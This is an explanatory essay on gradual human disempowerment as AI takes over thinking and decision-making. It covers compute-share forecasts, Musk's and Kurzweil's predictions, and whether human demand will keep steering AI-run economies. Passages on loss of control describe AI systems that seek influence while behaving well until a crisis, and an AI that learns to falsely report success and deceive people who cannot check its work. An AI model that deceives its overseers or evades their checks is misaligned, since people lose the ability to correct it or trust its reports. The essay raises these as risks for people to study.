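# The long-run role of humans as AI comes to do most thinking and deciding

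## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial intelligence (AI) now does some of the mental work that only people used to do, such as writing software, drafting documents and comparing offers. If it keeps improving, AI systems may come to do most of the world's thinking and make most of its decisions. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked what role people would then have. Some expect people to keep directing events as customers, owners or voters, or through the values they build into machines. Others expect people to gradually lose control, even if nobody intends it and no machine rebels.

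The question of humans' long-run role starts with why modern economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours concedes in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that they also produce wars and pollution, but on the whole populations have grown, and people have become richer and live longer. One explanation is that people keep their institutions serving them by voting and choosing what to buy. The paper *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on another explanation, that these institutions cannot run without people. A firm needs workers, a state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a custom or an idea needs human minds to carry it. If AI could fill these roles, institutions might lose much of their reason to serve people. "Gradual disempowerment" is the term for this outcome, a slow loss of human influence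 as AI replaces people in most social functions, without any AI seizing power.

Nobody can test this explanation directly, because no large society has ever run without the work of its people. Kulveit and colleagues remark that the effect is hard to recognise for the same reason. Institutions might go on serving people long after they stop needing them if law, habit and moral conviction are the main reasons they do so now, but they might not if the main reason is that they need people. In the field's terms, the dispute is over what keeps institutions "aligned". Alignment is the degree to which a system, whether an AI model or an institution, does what people want.

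### Three claims

Three claims recur in the debate. The first is that human demand drives and directs AI development, because companies build what people will pay for. The second is that humans will make up a shrinking share of total intelligence, meaning the combined thinking capacity of humans and machines. The third is that human values persist in what people build, so even very capable machines would keep some of their makers' values.

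These claims are independent, so one can be true while another is false. Suppose a country automates its food supply from field to shop, and the human share of the thinking involved falls to almost nothing. Households still have money and the system grows what they order, so human demand steers it. But its designers told it to maximise repeat orders, and it has learned to sell snacks that most buyers wish they could give up. The system therefore responds to human demand without preserving human values. Suppose instead that households lose their income and the farms switch to growing fuel crops for automated factories. Human demand then steers very little, yet the system may still deal honestly and keep the rivers clean because its builders trained it to. The problem with the snacks also doesn't depend on humans having a small share of intelligence, since food companies with entirely human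 staff already have it.

### Survival, welfare, influence and purpose

People arguing about the future of humanity often confuse four things. Survival is whether people exist. Welfare is how well their lives go. Influence is how much events depend on what people want. Purpose is whether people have things to do that matter to themselves or to someone else.

In ordinary life, people can already have much of one of welfare, influence and purpose but little of another. A small child in a loving home has high welfare but almost no influence over the household budget. A nurse in a besieged city may have a strong sense of purpose but very low welfare. Someone with shares in a pension fund has very slight influence over companies and probably gets no purpose from it, while a keen gardener has plenty of purpose but no influence beyond the garden.

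The same distinctions apply to humanity as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper that classifies the ways a civilisation could fail, describes a future in which people remain numerous and materially prosperous but permanently lose influence over where civilisation goes. Disempowerment is permanent in this sense when people have lost that influence and have no realistic means of restoring it, which could happen even while parliaments continued to meet. The paper rates effective human agency on a scale from 0 to 1 and separately estimates the likelihood of a permanent loss, since people might have little influence for a time and still be able to regain it. It also acknowledges that such a rating doesn't show how influence is distributed among people. This is a serious gap, because "human influence" might score well if a dozen people commanded all the world's AI systems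 and nearly everyone else had no influence.

Some futures in which humans have no influence look attractive. 80,000 Hours describes versions of disempowerment that could pass for a utopia, with people happy and flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems manage and ultimately control. This raises a question about values, whether such a future would be good enough, and a factual question, whether people's welfare would last. People without influence would stay well off only as long as whatever held power kept providing for them. Kulveit and colleagues consider even extinction a plausible outcome, on the grounds that human flourishing takes up a substantial part of the world's resources.

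"Disempowerment" can also refer to something that happens to an individual. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, calls this "situational" disempowerment. Deferring to a chatbot counts only if it has some further effect, such as leaving the user with a distorted picture of reality or with value judgements that are not really their own. The study distinguishes this from the more permanent and structural loss that concerns Kulveit and colleagues, but suggests that the first could lead to the second. Teams of people and AI systems might produce work that reflects human values less faithfully than people alone would, and might still outcompete people working alone because the teams are faster or more capable. Important work would then drift away from what people want, even though people still took part in it.

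### Explicit and implicit influence

Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to illustrate how influence works at present. People in rich countries can rely on being able to buy it because a long chain of others, from farmers and agricultural scientists to logistics workers and baristas, does its part, mostly out of self-interest. Nobody in the chain needs to care about the drinker, who has money mainly from doing useful work in some other chain. The same pattern holds across the economy, with people at both ends of most transactions. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the total output of the economy), and pay for labour is about 60%. They add that they have simplified the picture, and that monopolies and other market failures affect the coffee trade too.

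Explicit influence is the influence people exert on purpose. A coffee drinker can boycott a brand or pay extra for beans from growers she approves of. Dockworkers can strike, and voters can elect a government that restricts pesticides. Implicit influence is the influence people have because firms, states and cultures cannot run without their work and thought. A café owner who needs baristas must offer conditions they will accept, even if nobody campaigns for those conditions. A farmhand who thinks a chemical is dangerous can leave it unused.

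Everyday purchases are a borderline case. Kulveit and colleagues list consumer choice among the explicit controls, but later treat the preferences people reveal through ordinary buying as implicit. It is simpler to class all buying as explicit, since buyers can redirect their money at will, and to keep "implicit" for dependence on human work and thought.

If AI replaces the farmhands, the shippers and the baristas, strikes lose their force because the employer has a substitute. A spraying robot applies whatever its program specifies. The drinker's boycott still works while she has money, but if AI has taken her job too, that money must come from somewhere else, such as shares or a state payment. The two kinds of influence are therefore linked, since much of the explicit kind depends on income and bargaining power that people have only because somebody needs their work. Anyone who checks only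 whether people are still allowed to vote and shop will miss this.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The loss can stop at different points. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but steer a falling share of what happens. Goods such as coffee get cheaper and better, and the national accounts show rapid growth. But more and more of that growth consists of things no human asked for, such as vast computing facilities that serve other AI systems. Suppose, hypothetically, that household spending starts at 70% of the economy, as in the United States, and then doubles while the whole economy grows a hundredfold. Households would be twice as rich as before, but their spending would make up 1.4% of the economy.

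In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs, although the economy around them is rich. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, which would raise the price of anything that depends on them. Or businesses might stop maintaining supply chains that only human customers use, because other customers pay better. Some things, such as virtual entertainment, could stay plentiful. Kulveit and colleagues also use the term for a world whose systems feed and house people much as an industrial farm keeps cattle. The cattle get what they need, but they do nothing to secure it and could do nothing if the feeding stopped.

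How easily relative disempowerment becomes absolute depends a good deal on the goods in question. If factories can make more of something at a steady price, a household that is twice as rich can buy twice as much of it, however small its share of the economy. But the supply of land is fixed. If every buyer in the invented example spent the same fraction of its budget on land, each would get land in proportion to its share of total spending, and households would end up with a fiftieth of the land they started with. People who already owned their land, or whose laws reserved it for human use, could avoid this. Whether relative disempowerment becomes absolute therefore depends partly on prices and partly on whether property rights and political protections hold.

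### Where the worry came from

This worry predates the computer. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from the English writer Samuel Butler. Butler applied the idea of evolution to levers, watches and steam engines, and concluded that people were creating their own successors. He thought machines would come to treat humans as humans treat horses and dogs. Humans would be well cared for and probably better off than before, but no longer in charge. He expected machines to be kind because they would need people to feed, repair and reproduce them, though he allowed that they might one day reproduce without help. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun.

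The American mathematician Norbert Wiener returned to Butler's warning a century later, when machines had begun to do some thinking. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the belief that people can always step in and correct a machine they built. He pointed to draughts programs that learned from past games and could outplay their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours. His main concern was speed. A bottle factory whose program maximises production could do exactly what its program requires and still bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

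In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec turned Butler's passing thought about reproduction into a forecast. He wrote that human culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings", but that machines would eventually handle their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement, and culture could then continue without people. He thought of these machines as humanity's offspring.

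Much of the later writing on the dangers of AI described a more abrupt change, in which a single powerful system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that failure would probably not look like this. Machine learning helps more with goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, than with goals that are hard to measure, such as reducing actual crime. As more decisions pass to such systems, society's direction depends less on human intentions and more on what is measured, and there may be no point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The second half of the essay describes a more sudden collapse, in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until some crisis, after which people cannot recover control.

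This was mostly a shift of emphasis. Christiano noted that none of his concerns was new, and Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a forerunner. But slow scenarios became more common after 2019. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described automated companies that deal mainly with one another until nothing in their business gives them a reason to protect people. Kulveit and colleagues built on such work in 2025 with a six-step argument covering the economy, culture and the state. By December 2026 people were calling the choice itself "handover". In *AI #197*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported that many people now said they opposed handing the future to AI, and that many also recognised how strong the forces pushing towards it would be. He complained that opposing a handover does not amount to a plan for avoiding one.

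### What AI systems do at the end of 2026

AI systems can now carry out whole tasks, though unevenly and mostly on human instruction. In *AI in 2026*, a review of the year for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, Harsh Shivam (2026) describes "agents", systems that pursue a goal through several steps. They can find an error in a program, write the repair and test it, or compare flights and book one after the user approves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Results varied widely with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of new models to 25% for writing the code that runs finished ones. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own products, and its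 staff know the tools unusually well, so the figures may overstate how well agents would do in other workplaces. *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that weekly requests to its most capable models, per active business user, grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November, compared with 1.4-fold for requests of all kinds. AI does not yet do most of the thinking even at OpenAI, where agents working alone still fail at about two in three of the longer research tasks and people remain central to the work.

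## How small the human share of total intelligence could become

People still do most of the world's thinking, but some forecasters expect machines to overtake them within a decade or so. Human thinking capacity grows only as fast as the population, while machine capacity has lately doubled every few months. If both trends continued, the human share of the total would fall towards zero.

### The forecasts

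The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), estimated that a computer would need about 10¹⁶ calculations per second to do everything one human brain does, though he noted that some estimates were a hundred times lower. He put the total for all living people at 10²⁶, based on ten billion brains. He set 2045 as the date of the "Singularity", his term for a profound and disruptive change in what people can do. He predicted that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote.

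Kurzweil's date for the Singularity comes from the falling price of computing, as the research group AI Impacts explains in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He expected that by the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. One year's spending would then buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶, and a year's spending would buy 10³⁵. AI Impacts points out that this compares one year's production of hardware with the whole stock of brains, though the error is small if hardware lasts only a few years. It also finds it unclear why the Singularity would come only when machines had a billionfold lead, more than a decade after they matched human brains.

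The price of computing has fallen more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip launched in 2022, performs about a tenth as many and sold for tens of thousands of dollars.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has made shorter-range forecasts without showing a calculation. In May 2024 he told a conference in Los Angeles that more than 99% of all intelligence would "eventually" be digital, Axios reported in *Musk* (2024). He also said there that AI had so far been terrible at answering his questions about rocket engines and electrochemistry. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted that AI would be smarter than all of humanity collectively by 2030 or 2031, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. In the interview *Elon Musk*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI might exceed the sum of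 human intelligence in "five or six years", and that people would later have less than 1% of the total. He repeated the forecast of about five years in July 2026, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026).

In a March 2026 interview with Musk, the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis said that humans will be a "microscopic minority" of intelligence (*Elon Musk*, 2026, an episode of Moonshots with Peter Diamandis). Musk answered "Yes" and extended the claim from the planet to the solar system. Musk often gets credit for the phrase, and Phillips, in *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence*, presents it as Musk's own wording.

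Musk has a poor record on the related question of when AI will become smarter than humans. In 2024 he predicted that this would happen by 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and no later than 2027. He also has a financial interest in rapid growth. SpaceX has merged with his AI company, xAI, and The Economist's interviewer remarked that, judging by its share prospectus, the company seemed to expect most of its revenue to come from AI. This doesn't show that he is wrong about 2031, but his word is weak evidence without a calculation to support it.

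### Working out the share

If H is human capacity and M is machine capacity, the human share is H/(H + M). H and M must be in the same unit, usually floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication.

H is the number of people, about 8 billion, multiplied by the FLOP/s that would match one brain. Nobody can measure that second figure directly, so researchers estimate it from anatomy. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith started from the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and he allowed 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be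 enough to match a brain, given the right software. With that value, H is 8×10²⁴ FLOP/s.

M can be estimated from the research organisation Epoch AI's count of AI chip sales, which it converts into equivalent numbers of H100s. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports a total of over 15 million in January 2026. Nvidia rates an H100 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI, so M is about 1.5×10²² FLOP/s. At the middle estimate of the brain's computing power, one H100 matches one brain, so the world's AI chips matched about 15 million brains, compared with a human population of 8 billion.

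Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that this stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At the middle estimate for the brain, M must grow about 530-fold to equal H, which takes 9.1 doublings. If each doubling keeps taking seven months, machines would match people in spring 2031. The human share would fall to 1% after another 6.6 doublings, in early 2035, when M reaches 99 times H. The table repeats the calculation for the low and high estimates for the brain.

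| FLOP/s per brain | All human brains (H) | Human share, January 2026 | Machines match people | Human share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 8×10²² | 84% | mid-2027 | spring 2031 |
| 10¹⁵ | 8×10²⁴ | 99.8% | spring 2031 | early 2035 |
| 10¹⁷ | 8×10²⁶ | 99.998% | early 2035 | early 2039 |

The middle row matches Musk's date, though nothing he said in these interviews shows that he reached it this way. Kurzweil's figure of 10²⁶ for all living people would put the crossing in mid-2033, close to the early 2030s he expected in 2005.

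A hundredfold change in the brain estimate moves every date by almost four years. The size of the starting stock matters much less. Cuofano (2026), in *The State of AI Compute*, a business newsletter, counts 21.3 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and using that number brings the 2031 crossing forward by less than four months. Epoch's growth rate also has a margin of error. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) puts the doubling time between six and eight months, which places the middle crossing between mid-2030 and early 2032.

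Uncertainty about how many FLOP/s a brain is equivalent to doesn't affect how quickly the human share would fall once the decline began. If M doubles every seven months, the share drops from 99% to 1% in a little under eight years. If people noticed the change when they still had 90% of the total, they would have about two years before they had only half.

The calculation depends on growth continuing, but Epoch's trend goes back only to 2022. It covers about seven doublings, and parity in the middle row would take nine more. Growth hadn't slowed much by the end of 2025; Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI compute tripled that year. But if each doubling took two years from January 2026, machines would match people in 2044 instead of 2031. Musk himself told Diamandis that AI breakthroughs usually follow an S-curve, with rapid growth that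 later levels off until another breakthrough.

### Power, chips and the physical ceiling

Electricity is the nearest obstacle. Epoch estimates that the chips in its January count needed over 10 gigawatts (GW), roughly twice what New York City uses. At that rate, the 8 billion H100s needed to match people at the middle estimate would draw more than 5,000 GW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI ran the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s on 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. At that ratio, the same 8 billion would need almost 9,000 GW. Better chips would reduce the requirement. OpenAI's computing per watt rose by about a third a year between 2023 and 2025. If that continued until 2031, machines could match people on between 1,200 and 2,000 GW, which is still more than twice the roughly 500 GW the United States uses on average.

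Musk's own remarks make it hard to see where so much power would come from. At Davos he said that chip production was growing exponentially, while electricity supply outside China was growing by at most 4% a year. He told Patel that gas turbines were sold out through 2030 because only three companies in the world cast the blades and vanes. Chips are also a constraint. He said a new chip factory takes about five years to reach reliable mass production, so one started after 2026 would add little before the end of 2031. In July he told The Economist that outside China, power and cooling were a slightly tighter limit than chips, while in China, which cannot buy the most advanced American chips, the limit was chips.

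Musk's answer is to put data centres in orbit, where a solar panel produces about five times as much energy as it would on the ground. He predicted that within five years rockets would be launching a few hundred gigawatts of AI capacity a year. Patel calculated that launching even 100 GW in a year would take around 10,000 flights of SpaceX's Starship rocket, more than one an hour. At Davos, Musk was still hoping to make that rocket fully reusable during 2026. Meeting the 2031 date would therefore require either a huge expansion of power supply on Earth or an orbital industry that hardly exists yet.

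The size of this obstacle depends on how much computing power it takes to match a brain. If 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough, machines would need only about 35 to 60 GW to equal everyone alive. When he spoke to Musk, Patel thought the world already had 20 to 25 GW of computing. If it takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, matching humanity in 2035 would require more than ten times all the electricity the world now generates.

The ultimate limits are much further away. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's output, or around 1.7×10¹⁷ watts. Chips as efficient as today's could turn that into roughly 2×10²⁹ FLOP/s, which at the middle estimate would leave people with about 0.004% of the total. Reaching Kurzweil's figure of 10³⁵ would require chips about 500,000 times more efficient, or energy collected beyond Earth. Musk told Diamandis that a million times civilisation's present electricity use would still be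 only about a millionth of the Sun's output. The correct fraction is closer to a hundred-millionth, which leaves even more room for growth than he claimed.

The economist Pascual Restrepo uses the human share of total compute to put a limit on labour's share of income. He takes his ceiling on total compute, 10⁵⁴ FLOP/s, from Nick Bostrom. A single star could hardly power that much computing, because erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. At room temperature, the Sun's entire output would power only about 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. Reaching 10⁵⁴ FLOP/s would take millions of stars, or computers that erase almost no information. At that total, the human share would be less than one part in 10²⁹. Physics therefore will not keep the human share from becoming tiny, but we can't infer from this figure when that might happen.

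### Whether compute measures intelligence

FLOP/s measure hardware, and a chip with poor software can do an enormous amount of arithmetic without doing anything intelligent. Kurzweil acknowledged this, and AI Impacts quotes him as calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical". He expected brain research to supply the software in time, but AI Impacts objects that he never compared the pace of that research with the pace of hardware. Conversely, when engineers find a better way to train a model, the same chips can do more, but M doesn't change. The share calculation could therefore put the crossing too early or too late.

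Musk hasn't settled on a unit for intelligence. While talking to Patel, he wondered how many "petawatts of intelligence" would be silicon and how many biological, which suggests measuring intelligence by power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8 billion of them use 160 GW, about sixteen times what the world's AI chips needed in January 2026. By that measure, machines would overtake people around the start of 2029 if present trends held. But power consumption is a worse measure than FLOP/s, because an inefficient chip would count as more intelligent than an efficient one that did the same work.

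Adding up abilities is also doubtful, except for work that splits into independent pieces. A thousand adequate translators can get through about a thousand times as many documents as one, so "the sum of human intelligence" is a reasonable idea for translation. It has no clear meaning for work that depends on one very good insight. A thousand people who cannot follow a proof can't together do a mathematician's work, and a thousand copies of a weak chess program won't necessarily beat a grandmaster. Machines could pass the human total in FLOP/s and still be unable to do something that a few hundred specialists can do, or they could surpass the best specialists in every field while their total FLOP/s remained far below the human total.

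Much of M also does nothing useful at any given moment. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* explains that Epoch counts peak capacity, the most that the chips could do at full speed. An idle chip therefore counts as much as a busy one, and a million identical answers to the same question count as much as a million different ones. The computing that OpenAI's agents use on research tasks they fail to complete also counts in full. The same objection applies to people, who spend about a third of their lives asleep and often repeat one another's work. The comparison is fair if both sides stand for capacity, but misleading if the result is read as a share of the thinking that actually gets done.

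In *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*, the workplace analyst Josh Bersin rejects the comparison between AI and human intelligence because he thinks "being human" is what intelligence is all about. By that definition, the forecast is false no matter what machines learn to do. The definition also makes the question much less interesting, because a hospital that replaces its radiologists will care only whether the machine reads the scans correctly.

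Kurzweil would count the machines joined to a person's brain as part of human intelligence. He expected tiny robots in the bloodstream to connect people's brains to computers, and wrote that in the 2030s "the nonbiological portion of our intelligence will predominate". Counted this way, the human share could stay high even when almost none of it was biological. Musk's figure of less than 1% counts only biological intelligence as human, so the two men could expect the same hardware and still report very different human shares. A high share by Kurzweil's count would show that people had kept their influence only if they directed the machine parts of their minds. The share would be just as high if the machine parts mostly directed them.

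### From a small share to a loss of control

Musk thinks that the more intelligent party ends up in control. He told Patel that it was difficult to imagine people being in charge of AI if they had, say, 1% of the combined intelligence. If there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence, he said, it would be "foolish" to assume that people could keep any control. When The Economist asked whether people would be in charge in ten years, he thought it unlikely and compared them to chimpanzees, which do not run the world they share with humans. He thinks the best people can do is give AI good values. Patel pointed out that humans, in trying to understand the universe, have not expanded the chimpanzees' territory. Musk replied that humans have at least set aside protected areas for them.

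The chimpanzee comparison is about the gap between individual minds, while the forecasts are about total intelligence. Totals alone are a poor guide to control. By a common estimate there are about 10¹⁹ insects alive, and if each has around 100,000 nerve cells, insects have more than a thousand times as many nerve cells as humans. Humans have less than 0.1% of the combined total, yet they decide which fields to spray with insecticide. Insects have no common plan and no individual insect is clever, so their numbers don't give them control. AI systems could be both clever and well coordinated, and those are the properties that would threaten human control.

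Within human society, people who do a small share of the thinking often still control the outcome. Musk told Diamandis that Tesla has about 150,000 employees, so he supplies less than 0.001% of its brainpower and still directs it. Shareholders with no engineering knowledge appoint and dismiss the managers of engineering firms. Voters know less about interest rates than central bankers do, but they elect the governments that write the central bank's mandate.

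These arrangements work because the people in charge can see whether the results are good, get advice from someone with no stake in the answer, and replace whoever is failing them. They don't have to do the work themselves. A patient who couldn't perform an operation can still notice that his knee hurts after one, ask a second surgeon why, and refuse to return to the first. People could direct AI systems far more capable than themselves if they kept these ways to check and replace the systems.

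The results of an AI's work are often difficult to judge, and they become harder to judge as the gap between human and AI intelligence grows. Patel gave Musk the example of an AI that designs a rocket engine too complex for any person to check. If training rewards the AI for reporting success, it may learn to make false reports. Musk answered that reality is the best test, because a bad engine blows up. Patel replied that an AI could satisfy the laws of physics and still deceive people about what it had done. Musk's test works well for engines, which fail quickly and visibly, but it is much weaker for a pension reform or a new chemical in the water supply, where the damage may take decades to appear and have many possible causes.

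Independent advice may be scarce too. A surgeon giving a second opinion has her own training and reputation, and may be glad to find a rival's mistake. But if only an AI can check an AI, the checker might be a copy of the same model, or trained on much the same data, and could miss the same errors. Musk has suggested that competing AI companies test one another's new models for a week or two before release, since each would be eager to expose a rival's faults. That could work while people at those companies still understand the test results, but it would help less if they had to rely on their own AI to interpret them.

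A board can dismiss a chief executive because other people can do the job, and courts and police can remove him if he refuses to leave. Once no person can do the work, an owner can only exchange one AI system for another, perhaps one with the same faults. The chain of command would also change. Musk can direct 150,000 people because managers at every level understand the work below them and have roughly the same abilities as their own bosses. If people had 1% of the total capacity, each person would have 99 human brains' worth of machine thinking to supervise, so AI systems would have to do most of the supervising.

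Musk's conclusion therefore follows from a small human share only if AI systems also act on aims different from people's, and people can no longer detect this or do anything about it. A falling share makes that loss of oversight more likely, because there is more to check and people can follow a smaller part of it. But people could lose control long before their share fell to 1% if they handed over important decisions without checking them. They could also keep control well beyond that point if they maintained reliable tests and real alternatives.

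For now, people and their companies own the computers that run AI, but ownership is very uneven. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If humans kept control of a vastly larger machine intelligence by owning it, that control could belong to the heads of a few companies.

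## Whether human demand steers what AI produces

People who own no data centres can still influence AI companies by deciding what to buy. A company that makes things nobody wants eventually runs out of money, however capable its machines are. Production therefore seems to depend on what humans want even if machines do all the work, though this is less clear if the company's customers, suppliers and managers are machines too.

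### Chains of production that end in a person

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes an imaginary company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program. Each change raises profits. An algorithm-run fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials. If every company changed this way, the economy could keep building mines, roads and factories, and it would show all the usual signs of growth without serving any purpose outside itself.

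Alexander then gives a reason to think this won't happen. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other buyers. Later companies could sell to earlier ones, but however long this chain becomes, each company exists because another one pays it, and the money can be traced back to a human customer. Ownership works the same way. A fund may own a company, and another fund may own that fund, but a person put in the original money. People should therefore always be "the stockholders of last resort", he writes, though he adds in brackets, "is this right?"

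The argument explains how chains of production begin better than how they continue. A company that started out selling to people can switch to customers who pay more, as the battery company does when it turns to trucks. Shareholders also differ from customers, because most never ask what the company makes, and they receive a dividend whether it makes family cars or mining equipment.

Alexander considers several ways the chain could break. One is a closed loop, in which a steel company accepts mining robots as payment and a robot company accepts steel. The two could trade with each other forever, even if nobody else wanted either product. Whether such a loop could support itself depends on how much steel each robot's ore yields. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and digs up enough ore to make 15 tonnes before it wears out. Every two robots then supply enough ore for three new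 ones, and the loop grows without any human customer. If a robot's ore yields only 9 tonnes, the loop shrinks unless someone outside it makes up the difference. A real loop would also need energy, land, spare parts and computer chips, which it would have to produce or earn enough to buy.

He doubts that anyone would pay to set up such a loop, since no human wants one. It would have to arise by accident or be financed by a very rich person. His example of an accident is a pair of pricing algorithms that pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million. That loop only changed a price, which is much easier than running a steelworks. A government might want a loop, though, to keep mines and arms factories running if trade stopped. If people owned both companies, they could sell some of the steel or halt the robots whenever they liked, so the loop would escape human demand only if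 its owners couldn't or wouldn't take anything out of it.

Small distortions could also add up along a long chain. Alexander supposes that a hundred layers separate a raw-material company from human customers, and that each layer is slightly out of line with what the layer below it wants. If each layer passes on 99% of what the layer below wants, a hundred layers pass on 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The 99% is only illustrative, since nobody has measured it, and small changes to it greatly change the result. At 99.9% per layer, a hundred layers would pass on about 90%, and at 95%, less than 1%.

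The calculation assumes that wants can be measured on one scale, that every layer loses the same fraction, that the losses never cancel out, and that no company checks with anyone except its immediate customer. The last assumption is often false today. A car maker whose batteries catch fire hears about it from drivers and changes supplier, and a steel company can read forecasts of car sales. Distortions last longer where the next company in the chain gets exactly what it ordered. Alexander mentions proposals to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could profit from the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. The platforms would satisfy the traders, but he isn't sure which human need they would serve.

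Organizations run by AI could become customers themselves. A philanthropist might, for example, create an automated charity solely to support mathematical research. Alexander supposes that such goals might account for 0.1% of the demand in the economy and human preferences for the other 99.9%. Production would then still be overwhelmingly for people, because a buyer's influence depends on its share of the money. But the charity's share could grow, because it can reinvest everything it earns, while people spend much of their income on living. If it began with 0.1% of all wealth and grew 5% a year faster than everyone else's holdings, it would own half after about 140 years. At 10% a year faster, it would take a little over 70. The charity would have to postpone most of its support for mathematics until then, and governments could tax it or break it up in the meantime.

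Alexander calls all this speculation and doesn't expect the future to look like it. He thinks superintelligent AI would probably emerge suddenly from a laboratory before a whole economy could form around it. He also points out that even if the chain held, the economy could grow much faster than the human population. Companies would then have enormous capacity and only a few billion people to serve, and might deliver glacier water from Pluto to the very rich.

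### Growth without much more consumption

National accounts show how much of an economy's production goes to people directly. GDP counts only sales to final users. If $5,000 of steel goes into a car that sells for $30,000, GDP rises by $30,000, not $35,000, because the price of the car already includes the steel. Economists divide GDP into household consumption (about 70% in the United States), investment in things such as buildings, machines and software, government purchases, and exports minus imports.

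Statisticians count a new robot or data centre as a final purchase because the buyer doesn't use it up within the year. But a company buys a robot to make something else. A stricter definition of final demand, which is more useful for asking whom production serves, counts only spending on goods wanted for their own sake and so excludes investment. Government purchases have to be sorted case by case, since a school serves its pupils directly, while a state-owned steelworks makes material for other producers.

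An economy can grow quickly while consumption becomes a smaller share of what it produces. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year. Households consume 70, firms invest 20, and the other 10 go to everything else. Production then grows by 6% a year for 20 years, while consumption falls to 35% of the total and investment rises to 55%. By the end, the economy produces 321 units a year. Households are better off because they consume 112 units, 60% more than at the start, but investment has grown almost ninefold, to 176. Households bought only 42 of the 221 extra units, so firms looking for new business would have done much better to build equipment for other firms.

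Such growth doesn't necessarily depend on eventual human consumption, because a company's income can come from another company that is also investing. A robot maker earns real profits from a mine, even if the mine sells all its output to the robot maker. The usual objection is that such growth can't last, because investors are betting on later sales. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, observes that people own shares because they expect them to bring in income later. If the customers never arrive, the shares lose their value and the investment stops. This is a good reason to expect many AI projects to fail, but it doesn't show that the customers must ultimately be people.

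How long this can continue depends on the goals of the people or programs directing the capital. Savers who plan to retire will eventually want food and heating instead of more shares, and companies that can't supply these will disappoint them. Investors who always reinvest never test whether companies can supply them. The Soviet Union favoured heavy industry over household goods for decades because its planners wanted industrial and military power. An automated fund instructed to maximise its own value would never retire, and it might similarly favour investment over household goods.

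### Who pays for AI development

AI companies get their money from subscribers, business customers, investors and states, and they spend part of it on using their own systems. Subscribers are the clearest case of human demand. They can cancel if a chatbot gets worse or a rival suits them better. Users of a free version have less influence. If advertising pays for the service, the company also has to please advertisers, and it may earn more by keeping users online than by answering their questions quickly.

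Demand from businesses reflects human demand indirectly. A bank that pays for AI agents to write software may want to offer its customers a better service, or it may want to cut costs. Rising business use of AI can also overstate growth in what people want, since an agent may send hundreds of requests to finish one job that a person ordered.

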